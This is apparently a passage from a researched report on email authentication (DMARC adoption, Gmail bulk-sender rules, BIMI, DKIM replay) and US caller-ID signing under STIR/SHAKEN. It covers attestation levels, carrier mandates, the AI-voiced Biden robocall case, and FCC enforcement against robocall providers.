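Much of the variation in measured DMARC adoption comes from which domains are sampled. Large companies have security staff and brands that criminals want to imitate. EasyDMARC (2026) found records at 95 percent of the Fortune 500 and enforcement at more than 80 percent. A sample of 5.5 million domains includes many small businesses and abandoned websites. Many of these domains never send email, but phishers can still forge their names. Their owners could publish a reject policy without losing any legitimate mail.

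The two scans also use different definitions and were run 16 months apart. Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, counts any domain that asks for quarantine or rejection, while Länge and colleagues exclude those with a gap for subdomains. Given how slowly the Karlsruhe figures moved, I doubt that definitions and timing explain the whole difference between 64 and 47 percent, so the samples probably differ too.

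EasyDMARC, DMARCguard and Chenard's company, Palisade, all sell help with email authentication, so they have a reason to make the problem look large. Their counts are easy to check because DMARC records are public, and the academic figures are not much better. Their emphasis deserves more suspicion. For example, EasyDMARC stresses that only about 9 percent of domains combine enforcement with reports, but a receiver can reject a forged message whether or not the domain's owner gets a report.

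None of these scans measures how much email is covered, because a domain that sends a billion messages counts the same as one that sends none. The share of messages covered can differ widely from the share of domains. *DMARC Is a Proven Tool in the Fight Against Fraudulent Email* (2015), a release from the group behind the scheme, reported that 35 percent of the messages reaching large mailbox providers used domains with DMARC. Surveys cited by Länge and colleagues found DMARC records at fewer than 5 percent of domains until 2019.

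### What the mandates required

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01. It gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish DMARC records and a year to set the policy in those records to "reject". Most of the domains it covered had a reject policy by the one-year deadline.

Private companies faced no such requirement until the mailbox providers imposed one. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail sent to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023) wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75 percent. He also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, with Yahoo's support, to start in February 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025.

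Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who reaches that number once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From line, and publish a DMARC record, though a policy of "none" is enough. They must also offer one-click unsubscription from marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. Since November 2025, Google has enforced the rules more strictly by temporarily or permanently rejecting messages that don't comply.

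Google later reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. These are Google's figures about its own policy, and they don't show that phishing fell by 65 percent. The number of unauthenticated messages also falls when a shop's newsletter service starts signing its mail, which doesn't stop any criminals. The change is still useful, because filters can treat unsigned mail more strictly once few honest senders still send it.

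In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, an analysis of the top million domains, Berezin argues that the 2024 rules led domains to publish DMARC records but did not protect them. His best evidence is that the most common record, on 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and "p=none". Another 32,682 domains have the same text without the final semicolon. Together these make up a fifth of all the DMARC records he found, and none of them even includes an address for reports. He also found that the share of records at enforcement fell by 0.44 percentage points in a month.

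The share of domains that enforce their policies can fall even if none drops its protection, because every new record with a do-nothing policy lowers it. Länge and colleagues ran a fairer test by following individual domains. Of the 19,625 that began with a do-nothing policy and an address for reports, at least 11 percent had moved to full quarantine or rejection eight months later. Some owners therefore move to enforcement, but slowly, and the study can't show whether the providers' rules prompted them.

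Berezin is right that the rules did not bring most domains to enforcement, but they did not require it. Google and Yahoo required authenticated mail and a record, and got a good deal of both. The federal directive required rejection, and the agencies, which had to obey, largely complied. A private domain owner who moves to enforcement risks losing real mail and gains little from the providers. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article that he feared a quarantine policy would worsen his delivery problems, and that he had no time to process the reports.

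### BIMI, a logo in return for enforcement

Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) rewards domain owners for reaching enforcement. A company that has done so can publish a link to its logo in the DNS, and mailbox providers that support BIMI may show the logo beside its messages. Gmail also requires a certificate. The kind that earns a blue check mark typically costs more than $1,000 a year, and its issuer confirms that the company has registered the logo as a trademark.

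Uptake is low. More than three quarters of the domains in EasyDMARC's scan could not qualify because they did not enforce DMARC. A small firm that does enforce it may have no registered trademark, or may not think a logo in some of its customers' inboxes is worth the price.

The check mark also makes a mistake more harmful. In June 2023 Chris Plummer, a security engineer, reported a fraudulent message that Gmail had displayed with the logo of the delivery company UPS and a blue check mark. Google responded by requiring DKIM for the mark. SPF alone was too weak, because a company may list servers that it shares with thousands of strangers, any of whom might be able to send mail that passes SPF.

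### Mail that passes and deceives

A phisher who can't use bank.example can register a lookalike domain and give it its own SPF, DKIM and reject policy. He can also put the bank's name in the display name, the free text that many mail programs show more prominently than the address. Herr and Levine state that DMARC addresses neither trick. The bulk-sender rules don't stop him either, though complaints from recipients will eventually count against his domain.

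A criminal who steals an employee's password can write from the real account instead of a lookalike domain. The company's server signs the message, and it passes every check. This mail is harder to filter than ordinary spam because it comes from a domain with a good record going back years.

A DKIM signature doesn't depend on which server delivers the message or whose mailbox it ends up in. This saved Joe's forwarded message, but it also makes replay possible. Anyone who has a signed message can send it, unaltered, to any number of people, and it will still pass DMARC.

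In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson published a phishing email he had received. It came from no-reply@google.com with a valid Google signature. The email was about a subpoena for the contents of his account and linked to a fake support page on Google's free website service. The attackers had got Google's systems to send them a genuine security alert containing text they had chosen, then forwarded the signed alert to Johnson. Google said it was rolling out protections against the method.

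A receiver can't block every signed message that arrives by an unexpected route, because Suzie's college forwards her mail that way. Under DKIM2, the sender would sign the intended destination along with the message. Johnson's mail server could then have detected that Google had addressed the alert to someone else. An honest forwarder would need to sign for each new destination, so DKIM2, like ARC, depends on colleges and mailing lists upgrading their software.

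## Telephone calls from 2009 to 2021, from caller-ID spoofing to mandatory signing

An older telephone exchange needed only the dialled number to pass on a long-distance call. The connected circuit carried voice in both directions, so the exchanges had no use for the caller's number. *STIRred AND SHAKEN* (2023), an essay on the blog Computers Are Bad, recounts how US phone companies later added two numbers for the caller. The first was a billing number, so that each company on the route knew whom to charge. The second was caller ID, which told the recipient who was calling and how to call back.

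The displayed number often differs from the number of the line in use, for good reasons. A firm with several call centres wants customers to see its main number, regardless of which centre is calling or which carrier is cheapest that day. A doctor who phones a patient from a mobile may want to show the office's number so that the patient doesn't call back on the private one. Phone companies therefore let business customers with suitable equipment set the displayed number themselves.

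Nobody checked what those customers entered. Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig (2014) explain in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* that the system worked for so long without checks because there were few carriers, they trusted one another to supply accurate numbers, and regulators could punish any that didn't.

Internet telephony removed those conditions. It sets up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). The opening message, called an INVITE, has a From line that the caller's software fills in, much as in email. A small company abroad could now carry calls that showed US numbers. At a 2012 Federal Trade Commission summit, AT&T fraud investigator Adam Panagia said that spoofing had once required expensive equipment and advanced knowledge, but that free software had made it possible for amateurs. Patrick Cox, whose company sold caller-ID checks to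 businesses, dated the change to about 2004. *Caller ID Spoofing and Call Authentication Technology*, by Schulzrinne, Panagia and colleagues, includes both men's slides.

Some spoofers pose as a particular person or company. For example, some voicemail systems played a customer's messages without a password when a call displayed the customer's number, so a spoofer could listen to them. Robocallers mostly want to avoid being found. *Secure Telephone Identity Credentials* (Peterson and Turner, 2018) notes that people are less likely to answer a call with a withheld number, so a robocaller does better to display one, and almost any number that can't be traced to him will do.

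### The ban on deceptive spoofing

The first US response, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, became law in December 2010. It bans sending misleading caller ID "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Because the ban requires such intent, it does not apply to a doctor or call centre that displays a different number for legitimate reasons.

The ban did little to deter people who were already committing fraud, since the authorities still had to find them. The 96 million calls in the Abramovich complaint came in late 2016, six years after the ban. Panagia showed a robocall's route that used both internet and older equipment and passed through three other companies between the robocaller and AT&T. Because the displayed number was false, an investigator had to trace such a call from the receiving end, starting with the number called and the time. AT&T could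 identify the company that had handed it the call, that company had to search its records for the one before, and so on back to the source.

Phone companies also had trouble refusing the traffic. Common-carriage rules, which stop large carriers from shutting out small ones, limited carriers' right to block each other's calls. Robocallers mixed their calls with genuine ones, so a carrier that cut off the company delivering them would also have blocked calls its customers wanted, as Computers Are Bad points out.

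### Earlier designs

Engineers had been trying to secure caller ID in SIP since the early 2000s. In the simplest design, which many phone companies adopted, one company tells the next the caller's number in a line added to the INVITE. The line is unsigned, and Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the design was only as good as the least trustworthy company using it.

A 2006 design added a signature, but its certificates covered domain names, not telephone numbers. The signature also covered parts of the INVITE that equipment at the border between two networks routinely rewrites, so it would have broken, much as a DKIM signature breaks when a mailing list adds a footer. Another design, VIPR, had two office phone systems compare details over the internet after an ordinary call to confirm who held the number. That could protect later calls between those offices, but a robocall usually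 comes from a number that has never called before.

The IETF, which had also standardized the email schemes, started again in 2013 with a working group called STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited). Its method, defined in three standards from February 2018, signs much less of the call. *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (RFC 8224, Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) covers signing and checking. RFC 8225 defines the signed token, called a PASSporT, and RFC 8226, by Peterson and Turner, defines the certificates.

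These standards leave many choices open. Two US industry groups, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum, made those choices for phone companies in a specification called *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)*, first published in January 2017.

### One call through STIR/SHAKEN

Suppose a clinic at 1 215 555 0121 calls a patient at 1 215 555 0131, and every company that carries the call uses internet technology.

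1. The clinic's phone company, the originating provider, identifies the customer placing the call and checks whether that customer may use the number.
2. It chooses an attestation level, A, B or C, to show how much it knows.
3. It writes a token containing both numbers, the time and the level, and signs the token with its private key.
4. It puts the signed token in the INVITE, in a line called the Identity header, with a link to its certificate.
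5. Any companies in between pass the header along.
6. The patient's phone company, the terminating provider, fetches the certificate or uses a stored copy, and checks that it comes from an issuer it trusts.
7. It checks that the time is recent, recommended as within 60 seconds, and that the signature matches the numbers in the INVITE it received.

The main part of the decoded token has five fields. The values below come from the sample token in Wendt and Barnes (2019), *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension*.

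| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| attest | A | The attestation level |
| dest | 12155550131 | The number called |
| iat | 1443208345 | The time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, here 19:12:25 GMT on 25 September 2015 |
| orig | 12155550121 | The caller's number |
| origid | 123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000 | A code that the originating provider can use to find where the call entered its network |

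A short header, not shown, names the signing method and the location of the certificate.

The token includes the number called and the time to prevent replay. A robocaller who copied this token could use it only to call the same patient, showing the same clinic's number, within about a minute. The phishers who replayed Google's signed alert by email faced no such limit.

But signing the destination number causes problems when calls are legitimately forwarded. If the patient has forwarded her calls to her daughter's phone, the daughter's phone company receives a token for a different number, and the check fails. Engineers were still discussing how to handle this in June 2021, according to *Issues in Calling Line Identification (CLI) Authentication in the United Kingdom* (Shockey, 2021), a consultant's report to the British regulator on the experience in North America.

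The recipient's phone company decides what to do with the result of the signature check. Under the 2018 standard by Peterson and colleagues, checking a signature does not require any particular treatment of the call. The company may feed the result into the software that labels suspected spam, show the customer a tick, or do nothing. Shockey found that calls without a signature normally went through, and that recipients weren't told the signature was missing.

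Any company that handles a call can read its token. The FCC describes the provider as encrypting the call information, but the provider only signs it, which does not hide it. In *STIR/SHAKEN: A Looming Privacy Disaster*, Brown and Grubbs, of the University of Michigan, object that each token is lasting proof that one number called another. A thief who steals a phone company's logs could prove that someone had called an abortion clinic or a journalist. They surveyed 29 providers and found that companies kept the tokens for weeks or months. DKIM signatures on leaked mail create a similar problem, but the phone token does not cover what the caller said, and more companies handle it.

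### What A, B and C mean

To give a call an A or B attestation, the signing company must have put the call onto the network itself. STI-GA, which sets policy for the US scheme, reprints the specification's conditions in its 2023 guidance, *Improper Attestation*.

| Level | Does the company know the customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | A clinic shows a number that this company assigned to it |
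| B (partial) | Yes | No | A call centre shows a client's number, and the company has not confirmed permission |
| C (gateway) | No | No | A call arrives from a foreign carrier |

The second condition for an A is looser than it sounds. A company can meet it by having assigned the number itself, through a business agreement, or with evidence that the customer has access to the number. The specification lets each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and warns only that the provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous it has been.

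This latitude existed because many businesses get their numbers from one phone company and place calls through another, to save money or to have a backup. The second company can't look up those numbers in its own records, so a strict rule would have denied an A to many honest callers. SIP Forum's *Study of Full Attestation Alternatives for Enterprises and Business Entities with Multi-Homing* (2020) examines this problem. Shockey reports that some phone companies were negotiating agreements in which the business would vouch for its right to the numbers, though nobody had yet decided whether that was acceptable. Under such an agreement, the phone company would sign a call with an A based on the customer's word.

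Nothing in the token lets the receiving company check the attestation level. Wendt and Barnes state that the company compares the token's numbers and time with the call itself, but that the token carries the attestation level only as extra information. According to the IETF's ballot comments on their standard, a member of its steering group found some of the definitions vague but voted yes to get the anti-robocall framework into use sooner.

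STI-GA's guidance treats an A on an illegally spoofed call as improper, and an unassigned number is an obvious sign of such a call. It also treats a B as improper if the company never validated the customer. But STI-GA was not considering enforcement against improper Bs, because it had no easy, objective way to tell whether a company knew its customer. It was not considering enforcement against improper Cs either.

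### Who may sign

The standard for this side of the scheme, ATIS's *SHAKEN: Governance Model and Certificate Management*, defines the roles but leaves open who fills them. In the United States, the industry runs the scheme under the FCC's oversight, with these parties:

- The Governance Authority (STI-GA), whose board represents different parts of the industry, sets the conditions for taking part and for losing the right to do so.
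- The Policy Administrator, a company called iconectiv, applies those conditions. It approves the certificate issuers and gives each accepted phone company a credential called a service provider code token.
- The certification authorities issue certificates to companies that present this token.

Certificates expire, so a phone company has to present its token again from time to time. If STI-GA revokes the token, the company can't get new certificates.

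The certificate identifies the phone company, and it can also limit which numbers the company may sign for. In the 2018 standard's example, the signer's certificate covers only the numbers from 1 215 555 1000 to 1 215 555 1999, so a signature on any other number would fail the check. Peterson and Turner also allow a certificate to give a provider's code instead of a list of numbers, which leaves the receiving company to find out which numbers belong to that provider. The US scheme uses provider codes. Computers Are Bad noted in 2023 that a receiving company had no way to check whether the signer was in a position to vouch for a particular number, although a database for this was in development.

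STIR/SHAKEN therefore authenticates the phone company, not the caller. A slide by Brown and Grubbs describes it as "NOT identity system for callers". This choice suited a network in which phone companies already kept records on their customers, and it spared hundreds of millions of people from having to obtain keys. It also made tracing faster, because an investigator who has a call signed with an A or a B can go straight to the company where the call began, without asking every company on the route. But a careless or dishonest phone company can sign a robocaller's calls with signatures that verify, as happened on a large scale after 2021.

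### Links that drop the token

Older telephone circuits drop the token because their signalling has no place for it. Most calls pass through several companies, and the first usually chooses the next by price and reliability. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) compares two routes between the same pair of phone companies. The token arrives when every link uses SIP, but it is lost when the second company converts the call for older circuits. The caller, the number and the first company's signature are the same on both routes, and the caller cannot choose between them.

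A call can lose the token even when all the equipment uses SIP. Phone companies typically end an incoming call at the edge of their network and start a new one, so they can apply their own routing and billing. The signature is lost unless the equipment copies the Identity header into the new INVITE. Mail relays, by contrast, normally forward a message with its headers intact.

Carriers kept the old circuits partly for commercial reasons. Smaller carriers told Shockey that some large incumbents refused to negotiate fair terms for exchanging calls over internet links. US rules on what carriers pay one another also favoured the older connections, even where an internet link was already in place. The sums were small, but they gave companies a reason to keep using equipment that drops the token.

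### From the Strike Force to the deadline

In August 2016, at the FCC's urging, more than 30 phone and technology companies formed the Robocall Strike Force under AT&T's chief executive, Randall Stephenson. Its members promised to speed up work on caller-ID signing, but signing remained voluntary. In November 2018 Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, demanded that the large carriers start signing calls the following year and threatened to regulate if they didn't. Several of the largest began to exchange signed calls in 2019.

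Congress then passed the TRACED Act by large majorities, and it became law on 30 December 2019. The act required the FCC to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN in the internet-based parts of their networks within 18 months. The FCC issued its order in March 2020 and set a deadline of 30 June 2021.

The large carriers supported a mandate. Shockey interviewed companies on both sides of the border and found a consensus that the scheme would fail unless everyone took part, and a worry that small companies would hold back without a mandate, citing cost or lack of expertise. The industry had accepted the same argument in the 1990s, when US law required phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when switching carriers. Email had no such mandate because no single regulator has authority over the world's mail servers.

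The FCC nevertheless gave extensions to the companies that had caused this worry. Providers with 100,000 or fewer lines got two more years, until June 2023. In December 2021 the FCC moved the deadline up to June 2022 for small providers that had no network lines of their own, after evidence that these providers were originating a disproportionate share of illegal robocalls. The FCC also gave an extension to networks on older equipment.

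A company with an extension still had to file a plan with the FCC describing how it would keep illegal robocalls off its network, and to answer requests to trace suspicious calls. Other phone companies could not accept calls from a company missing from the FCC's database, a penalty Shockey compares to excommunication.

When the FCC announced the mandate in March 2020, it estimated that eliminating illegal scam robocalls would save Americans more than $3 billion a year in wasted time and nuisance, and called STIR/SHAKEN an important part of achieving this. Signing alone could not eliminate the calls, but the FCC said it would make spoofing less effective and help law enforcement find the people responsible.

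The engineers had been more guarded. Shockey wrote in the month of the deadline that no "silver bullet" was likely to solve the problem. He estimated that perhaps 35 percent of US calls would go unvalidated unless the FCC set a date for retiring the older circuits, which it had not done. In 2014, Peterson and colleagues had warned that calls from the older network "may prove beyond repair". They expected secure caller ID to prevent impersonation, but to do less against callers who only wanted to stay anonymous. If numbers were cheap and the companies issuing them did not check who was requesting them, robocallers could keep switching from one real number to the next.

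## Telephone calls since the 2021 deadline, with signed robocalls and unsigned gaps

In August 2026, five years after the deadline for large US phone companies, 54.8 percent of the calls counted in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) arrived with a signature. That was the highest share since the counts began in 2021. TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software, and its figures cover calls that hundreds of its phone-company customers received from other phone companies. A call counts as unsigned if nobody signed it or if it lost its signature on the way.

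Most of the rise is recent. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) cites early statistics in which companies signed nearly 70 percent of outgoing internet calls, but only 15 to 24 percent of calls reached the recipient's company with a valid signature. By early 2025, TransNexus measured coverage at 42.8 percent. Coverage fell to about 38 percent that autumn, recovered to 42.3 percent in April 2026, and jumped 5.5 points in July alone, to 54.3 percent. TransNexus gave no reason for the jump, which could have come from one large carrier moving its traffic to internet links or from a change in who buys TransNexus's software.

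These averages hide a wide gap between large and small carriers. The call-analytics company TNS publishes separate figures for the seven largest, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. The 2023 figures below are from TNS (2024), the 2025 figures are from TNS (2026), and the latest are from a half-year TNS report (2026).

| Calls | Period | Share signed |
|---|---|---|
| Between the seven largest carriers | 2023 | 85% |
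| Between the seven largest carriers | 2025 | 85% |
| From the largest carriers to smaller ones | 2023 | 17% |
| Between smaller carriers | 2025 | 17.5% |
| Carriers outside the top seven | First half of 2026 | about 20% |

The large carriers had reached 85 percent by 2023 and have stayed close to that level since. The three rows for smaller carriers measure different things, so they don't show a trend, but all are low.

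TNS, like TransNexus, has something to sell. The release that reported the 17.5 percent figure also advertised a TNS service for moving small carriers off their old circuits. Call records are private, unlike DMARC records, so outsiders can't easily check either firm's counts. Still, the two firms, which compete for some of the same customers, describe the same problem.

### Why the old circuits are still there

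A small carrier pays for the equipment to replace its older circuits, but much of the benefit goes to people on other networks, who can then see that its customers' calls are signed. Its own customers receive more signed calls only if every other company on the route has upgraded. TNS also mentions a shortage of technical staff.

Small carriers put some of the blame on large ones. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups for competing and regional carriers, told the FCC that a lack of internet connections between carriers undermines the scheme. Shockey heard the same complaint in 2021, that large companies were refusing fair terms. Eight filers in the same round of comments as INCOMPAS and CCA raised the problem of older circuits, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

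Some providers may also prefer older circuits because they hide who signed a call. A provider that signs a robocaller's calls complies with the rule, but its name is then on every call unless an older circuit removes the signature before the call reaches the recipient's phone company. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some providers use these circuits deliberately to "launder their identity". The evidence is indirect. The number of companies authorised to sign kept growing while the share of calls arriving signed fell, but ordinary routing by price would produce the same pattern. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026) mentions only the older circuits and suggests no motive.

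US law lets carriers keep these circuits for now. A company with older equipment must either upgrade it or take part in industry work on a substitute for signing, and it has an extension until a substitute is available. In April 2025 the FCC proposed to declare that substitutes were available and to end the extension. Carriers would have to upgrade by a set date or adopt one of three methods published by ATIS, the standards group behind SHAKEN:

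- The companies send the caller information along with the call, using the older signalling. Each pair of neighbouring companies on the route needs an agreement to trust the other's information.
- The company that would otherwise lose the token posts it to an online database. The recipient's company looks it up by the two phone numbers. The databases share their records, so companies in the middle don't have to take part.
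- The companies use a database again, but neighbours on the route agree on which one. If any company with an older link on the route stays out, the token is lost.

In an earlier round of comments, cable companies argued that a mandate would discourage carriers from upgrading, since they would be paying to patch equipment they ought to replace. TransNexus favoured a mandate. ATIS itself warned the FCC in October 2025 that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". The FCC does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

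The second method creates a serious privacy risk. When the clinic in the earlier example calls its patient over an old circuit, a database company would receive an unencrypted record that the clinic called this number and copy it to every other database in the country. Adei and colleagues point out that any provider with a valid certificate could look up records of calls it did not handle. They built an alternative, Sidecar, in which only the companies handling a call can find and read its record, and the record becomes unreadable after it expires. In their tests, calls using Sidecar took a fraction of a second longer to connect. Phone companies have not yet had to show that it works at national scale.

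A company can also send an unsigned call over an ordinary internet link. The FCC's May 2026 proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), would bar phone companies from accepting such calls. A robocaller's provider that left off the signature would then have its call refused, whereas a forger loses nothing by leaving the signature off an email. If a call had crossed an old circuit, the company that converts it back to internet format could sign it again, but only with a C-level signature, because that company doesn't know the caller.

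### How robocalls came to have an A

Each month TransNexus identifies the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls. In July 2026 these ten gave an A to 98.6 percent of the calls they signed, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). Some of the ten may be small, because the ranking is by share rather than volume. The ten can also change from month to month, which would help explain why the figure swings so much. The June row below comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026).

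| Month in 2026 | Share of all calls arriving with an A | Share of the ten companies' signed calls given an A |
|---|---|---|
| April | 27.6% | 63.8% |
| June | 30.8% | 97.4% |
| July | 33.7% | 98.6% |
| August | 33.8% | 71% |

The clearest errors are A ratings for numbers that nobody could have the right to use, such as unassigned ones. The FCC quotes TNS data from the first half of 2025 in which some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of calls showing invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57 percent. In TNS's mid-2026 report, only 1.6 percent of invalid numbers got an A. Such a large drop in a year seems unlikely, so the figures are probably percentages of different totals.

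A provider has several reasons to grade generously. It earns money on the calls it carries, and checking a customer's right to thousands of numbers takes staff time. Other companies' filters treat a low grade as a warning sign, so a customer whose calls get a B or a C may find that fewer people answer, and move to a less strict provider. The recipient's company can't tell whether a provider checked carefully before giving an A, and until recently a careless provider ran little risk of losing its right to sign.

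STI-GA, the industry body that runs the US scheme, can revoke a provider's right to sign calls. It told FCC staff that it had never permanently done so on its own initiative, except when companies failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It has acted on FCC orders, and in other cases the provider fixed the problem and kept or regained its right to sign. To join, a company needs a company code, a revenue form on file and a listing in the FCC's database, none of which establishes that it is a genuine business. The FCC is also worried that a firm that issues signing certificates can own, or share an owner with, a phone company that receives them. As far as the FCC knows, STI-GA has never suspended or removed an issuer.

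Some calls get the wrong grade because the signing company lacks information about the caller. This can happen when a business gets its numbers from one company and calls through another. It can also happen when a business buys phone service from a reseller several steps removed from the signing company, which then knows the reseller but not the caller.

Other robocalls get an A that is correct under the rules because they are placed through a SIM box, a device that holds many ordinary mobile SIM cards. The mobile carrier sees its own customers calling from numbers it assigned to them, which meets the conditions for an A. The caller ID on such a call can be genuine, although TNS describes this as a way around the checks.

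Under FCC rules that took effect on 18 September 2025, a provider may still hire a technical firm to sign its calls, but it must choose the grade itself and use its own certificate, so the signature identifies the company responsible. The rules don't stop a provider from giving every caller an A. They probably explain part of the growth in authorised signers, since STI-GA (2026) reports that FCC orders both added and removed many companies during 2025.

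Under the FCC's May 2026 proposals, a provider would have to meet the agency's know-your-customer rules before giving a call an A or B grade, resellers would have to grade their own customers' calls, and STI-GA would have to vet applicants and investigate complaints.

### The imitation of President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician in New Orleans to make the recording with an AI voice tool. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls.

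Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of these calls onto the network and gave each an A, the highest grade, without checking who held the number. According to the FCC, Lingo relied on its customer's certification that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used. The certification was worthless in this case, and thousands of voters received calls showing a forged number.

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces suspicious calls under FCC oversight, followed the calls back to Lingo, which identified its customer as Life Corporation, a Texas company. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, New Hampshire's attorney general named both companies, and the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying the traffic. Two days later, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under existing robocall law, which generally requires the recipient's consent.

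Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed, and to verify its customers' numbers more carefully. That comes to about $250 for each wrongly graded call, far more than a phone company earns by carrying one. The next month, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the spoofing. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges, including voter suppression.

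With a correct grade, the voters' phone companies would have known that nobody had confirmed the caller's right to use Sullivan's number. They might well have delivered the calls anyway, since legitimate calls often get a B or a C too. The grade would not have exposed the voice as fake, because the signature covers the number and not the sound.

### Volume, spoofing, tracing and blocking

The number of robocalls has not fallen with signing. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) uses a consumer group's figures to put the US average for 2025 at 2.56 billion a month, the highest since 2019. This average apparently excludes many wanted calls, such as school notices, because the paper also gives a total of 4.1 billion for December alone. By its figures, robocall complaints to the national Do Not Call registry also rose, from about 1.1 million in 2024 to 1.6 million in 2025. Robocalls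 might have increased even more without signing, since AI has made convincing voices cheap to produce.

The effect on spoofing is harder to measure. TNS found an A, or "full attestation", on 17 percent of confirmed spoofed calls. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found an A or a B on more than half. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and the second figure includes B grades. About a third of all calls in TransNexus's data arrive with an A. If that figure is comparable to TNS's, spoofed calls were about half as likely as calls overall to have an A. An A is therefore some evidence that a call isn't spoofed, but much weaker evidence than the name "full attestation" implies.

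Signatures have helped most clearly with tracing calls, because a signature that stays with the call identifies the company that signed it. They help less when the call has only a C-level signature from a gateway, which shows just where the call entered the country, or when the signing company ignores investigators. Phone companies must answer a traceback request within 24 hours, but not all of them do.

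Blocking software can also use the grades. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6 percent of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8 percent of those with a B and 7.8 percent with a C. A filter can give these differences some weight but can't use them alone, because more than 92 percent of the C calls were not robocalls, and TNS marks 10 to 12 percent of the calls that pass the signature check as unwanted. Blocking by grade could also hurt people with little control over how their calls are routed. Convo, a video relay service for deaf callers, told the FCC it feared its users' calls would get a C and phone companies would block them.

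### What people make of a label

Some phones show a tick or the word "verified" when a call passes the check. Recipients may think this means the caller is honest, but the check covers only the number. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which users had trouble interpreting the results for signed calls with different grades.

In *Are You Going to Answer That?* (2020), Sherman, Bowers and colleagues tested the warnings in anti-robocall apps. The best designs made people up to 43 percent less likely to answer a suspicious call, but the benefit disappeared when the caller used a little information about the target, such as a familiar number. A scammer who can spoof the number of someone's bank or relative may therefore defeat a good warning, which is a strong argument for authenticating numbers. A tick that wrongly marks a familiar number as verified could also do a lot of harm.

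The FCC (2025) has acknowledged that authentication often does not let customers "know who is calling". It proposed barring phone companies from showing customers that a call has an A-level attestation unless they also show a verified name for the caller. TNS replied that the FCC first had to fix the problem of calls wrongly given an A, or the names would be unreliable too. A fraudster with a verified-looking name would be more convincing than one with only a number.

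### Cutting off providers, and making them pay

The FCC's strongest tool is removing companies from the Robocall Mitigation Database, the list of companies whose calls other providers may accept. A removed company can refile only with approval from two FCC bureaus (Mintz, 2025).

The FCC used this power sparingly at first and then in bulk. It removed more than 1,400 companies between January 2025 and November 2026, according to Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*. Over 1,200 of them were expelled at once in August 2025 for deficient filings. The total is therefore a better measure of paperwork failures than of robocalls, though a company that can't keep its filing in order may not be watching its customers either.

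The removals in the autumn of 2026 were more targeted. The FCC (2026) cut off 14 companies on 2 September for breaking its robocall rules. In October it ordered carriers to block Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal calls or to correct its filing (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). It also removed Mexico IP Phone for using deceptive methods (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*). On 13 November it removed eight more companies that had repeatedly ignored traceback requests, and gave other carriers two days to block them. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, says this was aimed at espionage as well as scams.

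Removing a company from the FCC's robocall database stops its traffic, but the company keeps the money it has already earned, and its owners can try to register a new company. Forty-nine attorneys general have sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening the database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wants providers to face financial consequences for carrying scam calls. *Scam Robocalls: Telecom Providers Profit* (2022), which EPIC wrote with the National Consumer Law Center, argues that phone companies along the route make money from these calls and risk too little by carrying them. If they had to pay for the harm, they would check more carefully whose calls they accept.

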